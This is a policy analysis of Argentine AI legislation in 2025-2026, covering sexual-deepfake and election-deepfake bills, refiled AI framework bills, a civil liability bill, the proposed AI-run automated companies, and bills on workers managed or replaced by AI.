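By 2026, harm from sexual deepfakes was easy to find in schools. In July, pupils and families from two secondary schools run by the University of Buenos Aires accused eight boys aged 13 and 14 of sharing folders of deepfakes and intimate photographs in a WhatsApp group. In October, parents at a school in Lomas de Zamora said pupils had made and sold fake nudes of at least 50 girls. Diario Lateral's *La Libertad Avanza no quiso prohibir los deepfakes sexuales* (2026) recounts both cases. None of the criminal bills would fully deal with them, because a 13-year-old is too young to be prosecuted in Argentina.

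Two senators, the Peronist Anabel Fernández Sagasti and Alejandra Vigo of Córdoba, had filed bills on sexual deepfakes that year. Fernández Sagasti asked for priority treatment on 9 April, and the Senate agreed, but her bill still went five months without discussion, Villegas reported in *Crear desnudos con Inteligencia Artificial no es delito*. On 26 November, in the last days of the ordinary sessions, Fernández Sagasti and Juliana Di Tullio asked the Senate to debate the matter immediately. The motion failed with 28 votes in favor and 43 against. It needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 48 of 71.

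Patricia Bullrich, who leads La Libertad Avanza in the Senate, said the government had already sent the Chamber of Deputies a bill on protection in digital environments. According to Perfil's *La Libertad Avanza votó en contra del proyecto para prohibir la creación* (2026), she proposed combining the bills and debating them in the extraordinary sessions, saying some technical points needed more study. Fernández Sagasti replied that the government's bill covered a much wider subject and that deepfakes were urgent. Carolina Losada, a Radical, wanted action but favoured merging the bills.

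Combining the bills is reasonable in principle because they clearly overlap. But the president sets the agenda of extraordinary sessions, so the offer meant little unless Milei included them. On the same day, the Senate voted 49 to 9 for prison terms of two to eight years for rural vandalism, so its majority was not generally reluctant to amend the Penal Code.

Perfil reported that Vigo's bill had a committee report, while Diario Lateral wrote that the committees had not produced one. Diario Lateral is probably right, because Perfil also reported that Vigo asked for a promise that the Justice and Penal Affairs committee would meet again to consider the bills. She would hardly have needed that promise if the committee had already signed a report. The committee's chair, Gonzalo Guzmán Coraita, said that the subject was on the agenda and that officials from Brazil, which has a law on it, would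 visit the following week.

In *El disciplinamiento sexual en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, Bruzzese (2026) still described the Senate debate as under way on 5 December. None of the sexual-deepfake bills appears to have passed either chamber. Without that approval, the 2024 bills, including the ruling party's own, lapsed on 28 February 2026. The 2025 bills from Lospennato, Romero, Milman and Aguirre have until 28 February 2027.

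### The fake Macri video and the election bills

Lospennato was also central to the debate on AI in elections. In May 2025 she led PRO's list for the Buenos Aires city legislature. On 17 May, the day before the vote, a fake video spread on X that showed Mauricio Macri, the former president and PRO's leader, withdrawing her candidacy. PRO complained, and the city's electoral court ordered X to remove the posts, but by then people had been sharing the video for hours and the polls were about to open.

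El Cronista's *Tras el video generado con IA de Macri presentan un proyecto* reported signs that the AI-generated video of Macri had hurt Lospennato. She may have lost some votes because of it, but no one has shown that it changed the order of the parties. She finished third with about 16 percent, roughly 14 points behind the winner.

Three bills to amend the National Electoral Code followed within two months. All went to the committees on Constitutional Affairs and on Communications:

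- 2536-D-2025, from the Radical Julio Cobos and deputies of several parties, is meant to protect elections from disinformation spread through manipulated content.
- 3366-D-2025, from Oscar Agost Carreño, would disqualify candidates who manipulate voters with AI.
- 3728-D-2025, from Maximiliano Ferraro and five colleagues in the Coalición Cívica, aims to prevent AI-made election disinformation.

None of these election bills would clearly have applied to the Buenos Aires vote that prompted them, because the city has its own electoral code for city elections and the bills would change the national one. The national code already sets a prison term of two months to two years for anyone who uses deception to induce another person to vote a certain way or to abstain. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn fits that description fairly well, whatever technology produced it, but the existing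 offence can't be used to stop a video overnight.

Removing fake videos quickly during a campaign raises a free-speech objection. The Constitution protects publication without prior censorship, and the American Convention on Human Rights generally allows the state to punish harmful speech afterwards but not to block it in advance. A government with the power to remove fake videos could also suppress genuine but embarrassing recordings by calling them fake. Satire is also at risk, since a good parody of a politician is often realistic.

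Cobos answered in general terms, telling El Cronista that AI use has an ethical and moral dimension and that its limits are still blurred, which doesn't tell a judge where to draw the line. Cámara de Diputados' *Protección de la identidad personal frente a imitaciones digitales realistas* (2026) is better on this point because it expressly exempts satire, parody and political criticism. An even narrower rule could cover only false statements about the vote itself, such as who is standing or when the polls close. A judge can check such facts in minutes, and a ban on faking them would barely restrict political debate.

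Agost Carreño's penalty avoids prior censorship because it applies after publication. But the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that the state may bar someone from standing for office as a penalty only after a criminal conviction, and no court could reach one in the last days of a campaign. Prosecutors would also have to tie the video to the candidate, and most such videos come from anonymous accounts. If that link were easy to prove, a rival could fake both the video and the evidence tying it to the candidate.

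Some deputies have since proposed labels. A bill in the Cámara de Diputados (2026) would require them on AI-made content, partly to protect the democratic system. The Cámara de Diputados' *Regulación de la Manipulación de Imágenes Digitales y la Creación de Contenido* (2026) covers manipulated images and cloned voices shared publicly. Labels restrict speech less than removal, but someone who fakes a candidate's withdrawal just before a vote is unlikely to label the fake.

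The three bills of 2025 do not appear to have received a committee report, and none had become law by the national midterm elections of October 2025. Because they concern elections, they would also need the votes of at least 129 deputies and 37 senators. In late November 2026, the Senate approved electoral changes that suspend the compulsory primaries for 2027. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) mentions no AI rules among these changes. Each of the three bills will lapse on 28 February 2027, about eight months before the presidential election, unless one chamber passes it first.

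## The Congress of 2026: refiled frameworks, companies run by AI, and jobs

The Congress that received the 2026 AI bills was much friendlier to President Milei than the previous one. His party, La Libertad Avanza, won about 41 percent of the national vote in the October 2025 midterm elections. After the new members took their seats in December and some deputies changed parties, it had 95 of the 257 deputies, up from about 40, and about 20 of the 72 senators, up from six. It narrowly overtook the Peronists as the largest bloc in the Chamber of Deputies.

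The government still needs allies to pass a bill. It found enough in February 2026 for Congress to pass its labour reform, which won 135 votes to 115 in the Chamber of Deputies, according to El Destape's *Las últimas noticias de la reforma laboral de Milei hoy*. It can protect a veto without allies. Congress overrode several of Milei's vetoes in 2025, but La Libertad Avanza now has more than a third of the deputies, enough to block an override. If Milei vetoed an AI bill, Congress could override him only if some of his own deputies defected or stayed away.

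The party also chairs several of the committees that matter for AI. Damián Arabia heads Communications and Information Technology in the Chamber of Deputies. In the Senate, the party chairs Justice and Penal Affairs as well as General Legislation, which Nadia Márquez heads.

### Two frameworks return

The 2024 frameworks of Silvana Giudici and Juan Fernando Brügge lapsed on 28 February 2026, and both deputies filed new versions that year.

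Giudici changed very little when she refiled her bill. In the statement of reasons, published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, she describes it as the lapsed 4079-D-2024 presented again. It keeps the unused risk levels, the unpaid council and the soft labelling duty. Eight colleagues signed with her in 2024, but this time she signed alone. She also didn't update the background, which covers the EU's adoption of the AI Act in 2024 but not later changes to the Act.

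Brügge rewrote much of his bill with help from privacy specialists at the National University of Córdoba. He explained in the Chamber of Deputies that the European model had also changed. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a package that postponed the strictest duties for high-risk systems and added new bans.

| Subject | 3003-D-2024 | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four | Three: unacceptable, high and limited |
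| Human-rights impact assessment | Every AI project | High-risk systems only |
| Sexual deepfakes | No specific ban | Ban on tools made to produce them |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data |
| Fines | 1 to 1,000 Argentinos Oro | The same |
| Enforcement authority | INTI | INTI or whatever body replaces it |

The change to the impact assessment fixes the worst flaw of the first version. Companies would also get 24 months to prepare for the high-risk rules, and small firms would get templates and simpler procedures. The phrase about INTI's replacement is prudent because Milei issued a decree in 2025 to turn the institute into a unit of the economy ministry, though Congress overturned it.

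But Article 10 creates a new problem by requiring providers and users to put a permanent label on all content that AI generates or modifies, even partly. "Users" includes private individuals, and the article has no exception for small edits. An email would need a label if AI had corrected its grammar, and so would most photos from recent phones, whose cameras use AI to improve the picture. The minimum fine is one gold coin, worth about 930 dollars. INTI would presumably not pursue anyone over a holiday photo, but it could choose whom to punish because everybody would be breaking the rule.

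The rule on live biometric identification has a similar flaw. Police would need a specific federal law and a judge's permission, and could use it only for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or investigating murder and kidnapping. But the list ends with any other crime in which the suspect is caught in the act, which makes most of the earlier limits pointless.

### New bills on sovereignty, production and the state

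The Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* is the most ambitious of the new frameworks. It has four risk tiers like the EU's and, unlike Romero's bill, imposes few requirements on minimal-risk systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

A new National Agency for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA) would enforce the law. Two of its five directors would be chosen by open competition, the president would appoint one, and each chamber of Congress would appoint one by a two-thirds vote. This addresses the complaint that earlier bills let the president choose a compliant regulator. But the two-thirds requirement could leave seats empty. The national ombudsman's post, which needs two thirds of both chambers, has been vacant since 2009.

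ANIA would also have conflicting roles. It would run a state computing platform, manage a national AI fund and certify the government's own systems, so it would regulate a market in which it was a large supplier.

The *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva*, in the Cámara de Diputados, is an industrial policy bill. Companies that buy AI from registered Argentine suppliers would get a tax credit of 25 percent of the cost, or 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms. Developers of models trained on data relevant to Argentine production would get 40 percent of their research costs. The state would give domestic suppliers a 20 percent preference in its purchases and process its strategic data mainly on servers in Argentina.

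Total tax credits could not exceed 15 percent of a technology fund called FONETEC, which belongs to a "National Technology Strategy 2040" law that does not appear to exist. Until Congress creates the fund, no credits could be granted.

The bill's computing targets are also modest for its aims. It calls for 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, within five years, including a cluster able to train frontier models. Meta used about 16,000 to train one model, Llama 3.1, in 2024.

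Two narrower bills look more practical. The deputies Cristian Andino and Roxana Monzón want to regulate only the national government's own AI. Under the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), agencies would have to register every system, assess those that could affect people's rights before using them, and publish the general results of audits. The bill would also ban mass surveillance and social scoring, and let people find out whether AI had influenced a decision about them.

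Under the bill, AI could not fully replace human involvement in decisions that affect someone's benefits, job or access to public services. That is sensible for refusals, but the text seems to cover approvals too, so an official would have to take part even in granting a child allowance. The register has no exception for the armed forces or the intelligence service. More seriously, the bill contains no penalties, and the president would choose the authority that supervises the president's own administration.

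Pamela Verasay, a Radical deputy, avoided having to create a regulator by proposing to amend two existing laws, on data protection and on access to public information. In Cámara de Diputados' *Regulación del uso de sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), she and five co-signatories expressly rejected a general AI regime. Companies that need consent to process personal data would have to explain how their AI works and how it affects the result. The existing data-protection authority could ask a judge for permission to inspect AI systems. These changes would partly deliver the data-protection reform that Carrasco had called for at the 2024 hearings.

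One sentence would need redrafting because it would require anyone who uses AI to process personal data to ensure the "veracity" of its results, analyses or decisions, which no one can do for a prediction. A bank can test whether its model is accurate on average, but it can't guarantee that a particular applicant will default.

None of these bills appears to have received a committee report. When the deputies' Science and Technology Committee met on 30 June, it spent its time on subjects such as a student robotics team and Argentina's part in NASA's Artemis II mission, according to Cámara de Diputados' *Comisión de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación Productiva analizó proyectos de resolución* (2026). Arabia suggested joint meetings with his committee on shared subjects. A single meeting proves little, especially as members may have filed some of the bills later. By comparison, Daniel Gollán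 held seven sessions in 2024.

### Who would pay for harm

Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de responsabilidad civil por daños de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* deals with compensation. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that misses a patient's tumour, and the tool counts as high-risk. The developer would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. It could escape only by proving one of four things:

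- the patient alone caused the harm;
- an outside event beyond its control caused it;
- someone had substantially modified the tool without its knowledge, and that change alone caused the harm;
- nobody could have detected the risk when the tool entered service, and reasonable monitoring afterwards did not reveal it.

The hospital would share liability if it had misused the tool, failed to update it, skipped human checks or ignored a risk it should have known about. The patient could then claim the full amount from either party, and the two would divide the cost.

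For AI outside the high-risk category, the victim would have to show that the company failed to take proper care. If that failure probably caused the harm, a court would presume it did unless the company proved otherwise.

The bill is meant to make proof even easier in high-risk cases, but the drafting is circular. Under Article 8, a court would presume that the AI caused the harm once the victim had shown that the AI's output caused the harm. Article 8 bis is more useful. If the system is opaque, meaning nobody can properly reconstruct how it reached its result, the company would have to prove that it took full care and that the system was not to blame. A system would also count as opaque if the company refused to explain it or had kept no logs. Judges could order the company to hand over technical records, with protection for trade secrets.

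These rules resemble a directive on AI liability that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025. They would also help many victims, who under Article 1757 must now persuade a judge that a particular use of AI is a dangerous activity. But the bill could leave some victims worse off if the AI system is not on the high-risk list, because its operator could argue that the new fault-based rule replaces Article 1757, even where a judge would have found the activity dangerous.

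Developers and professional users of high-risk AI would have to buy insurance, with discounts for certified systems. This matters most when the developer is abroad, because if the hospital had done everything right, the patient might have only a foreign company to sue, and a policy valid in Argentina could be the only realistic source of money. Where insurers would not offer cover, the bill calls for guarantee funds paid for by the industry.

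### Companies run by AI

The government's own AI proposal is a reform of company law. On 29 May 2026, the government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the 1972 General Companies Law (Law 19.550), according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a note by the Argentine law firm Marval. The bill would give shareholders much more freedom to decide how their company works and would digitise company procedures.

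It would also create the automated company (*sociedad automatizada*), which algorithms or AI could operate without human workers. A related form is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members usually vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain.

The bill would determine who may run a company. It is not a general AI framework and has no risk tiers. It would not set rules for how banks test credit models or give rejected applicants the right to an explanation. Even if it passed unchanged, it would not achieve what the sponsors of the other bills want.

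Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the reform before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June, alongside Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies registry in the city of Buenos Aires, and Paula Taddei Farfán, a senior legal official. Taddei Farfán told senators that the reform aimed to strengthen economic freedom, make investment easier and cut regulatory costs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). She said the state would stop presuming to know better than private individuals how to organise their businesses. The reform fits Milei's wider plan to attract AI companies by regulating less than Europe does.

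Márquez adjourned the meeting without a committee report and announced more technical meetings. The debate was due to resume the following week (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*), but the bill stalled. On 31 July, *Avanza la ley de empresas sin empleados en Argentina* (Bianchi, 2026) still described it as advancing. On 11 August, *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reported that the ruling party was reviving it, so the bill probably made no progress in July.

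The committee took up the bill again on 11 August, when La Prensa's *Senado* (2026) reported opposing views on automated companies and DAOs. Specialists were still divided on 19 August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). At about the same time, the government decided to change the bill after weeks of objections, mainly about automated companies, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported. The new version would reportedly require a responsible person for each automated company.

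The critics' main objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The liability objection is the strongest. Directors of an Argentine company must act with the care of a good businessperson, and they can be personally liable for compensation if they don't. An AI has no money of its own to pay compensation, so someone could set up an automated company with very little capital, let it cause harm and avoid paying for it when the company went bankrupt.

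Sturzenegger replied that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe. He has a point, because people already hide behind shell companies with human directors who do nothing. But for the same reason, requiring a responsible person may not solve the problem, since an owner could pay someone with no money to take the role. If the law made that person supervise the AI seriously, the company would no longer be fully automated.

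To prevent money laundering, banks and registries need to know which people ultimately own a company. That is hard with a DAO if its members use pseudonyms and can sell their voting tokens in seconds. Sturzenegger's general assurance about safety doesn't address this problem, and neither does having a responsible person who isn't an owner.

The objection about jobs is weaker as an argument against this bill. Argentine law does not require a company to have employees, so a firm with one human director can already automate everything else. The reform would remove the director's job. It might make automation more attractive by reducing paperwork, but most jobs at risk from AI are in ordinary companies that the bill would not affect.

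The automated company would also conflict with the liability bill. That bill requires every professional user of AI to appoint competent people who can correct or stop the AI, which a company without people could not do.

Neither chamber appears to have approved the reform by early December 2026. It will not lapse until 29 February 2028, and Milei can put it on the agenda of the extraordinary sessions.

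### Jobs and management by algorithm

In November 2026, former foreign minister Santiago Cafiero and other Peronist deputies presented a bill to protect workers from being replaced by AI. According to Sieira, its main measures were retraining, priority for affected workers when a company fills other jobs, and penalties for companies that do not comply.

It is hard to prove that AI caused a dismissal, because Argentine employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason if they pay severance. A call centre that replaced half its staff with a chatbot would have little reason to say so. Giving affected workers priority for other posts would help at a bank with hundreds of branches but not at a small firm with no vacancies. A duty to retrain staff is easier to enforce if it begins when a company introduces the AI system, before anyone has lost a job.

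Other labour bills concern people whose work is already managed by algorithms. Bill 1369-D-2024, on platform workers, appears to have lapsed in February 2026. According to Brovelli's *Trabajadores de plataformas*, Peronists proposed new rules in June for work through apps, based on International Labour Organization principles, and asked Congress to change the recent labour reform.

Two more bills followed with consecutive file numbers. In 3931-D-2026, Strada, Olmos and Moyano (2026) argued that platforms shift business risk onto workers and use algorithms and AI to manage their working conditions. They meant the bill to complement a broader Peronist labour bill, 2462-D-2026. Their examples include domestic services, freelance work and telework as well as delivery and transport.

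The other bill, 3932-D-2026, would give platform workers a right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind the algorithms that affect decisions about them (Cámara de Diputados, 2026). The wording is almost identical to a 2021 Spanish law on delivery riders, except that Spain gave the right to works councils rather than to the workers themselves. A courier could learn, for example, that refusing three orders in an evening lowers their ranking. That would help them avoid the penalty, but the clause does not let them challenge it. A works council is also better placed than a single courier to understand a technical answer and bargain over it.

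Brügge's new framework also covers this subject. It classes AI used in hiring, dismissal and the distribution of tasks as high-risk when a human makes the final decision. Oddly, the literal wording leaves out an app that suspends couriers with no human involved, even though that is more dangerous. INTI could add such apps by resolution, and a court might include them anyway because the list of high-risk uses only gives examples.

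The labour bills face the same majority that passed the government's reform in February. No employers' group or official appears to have responded to the November bill in its first days. The ordinary sessions were about to end, so its sponsors had almost no time to get a hearing that year.
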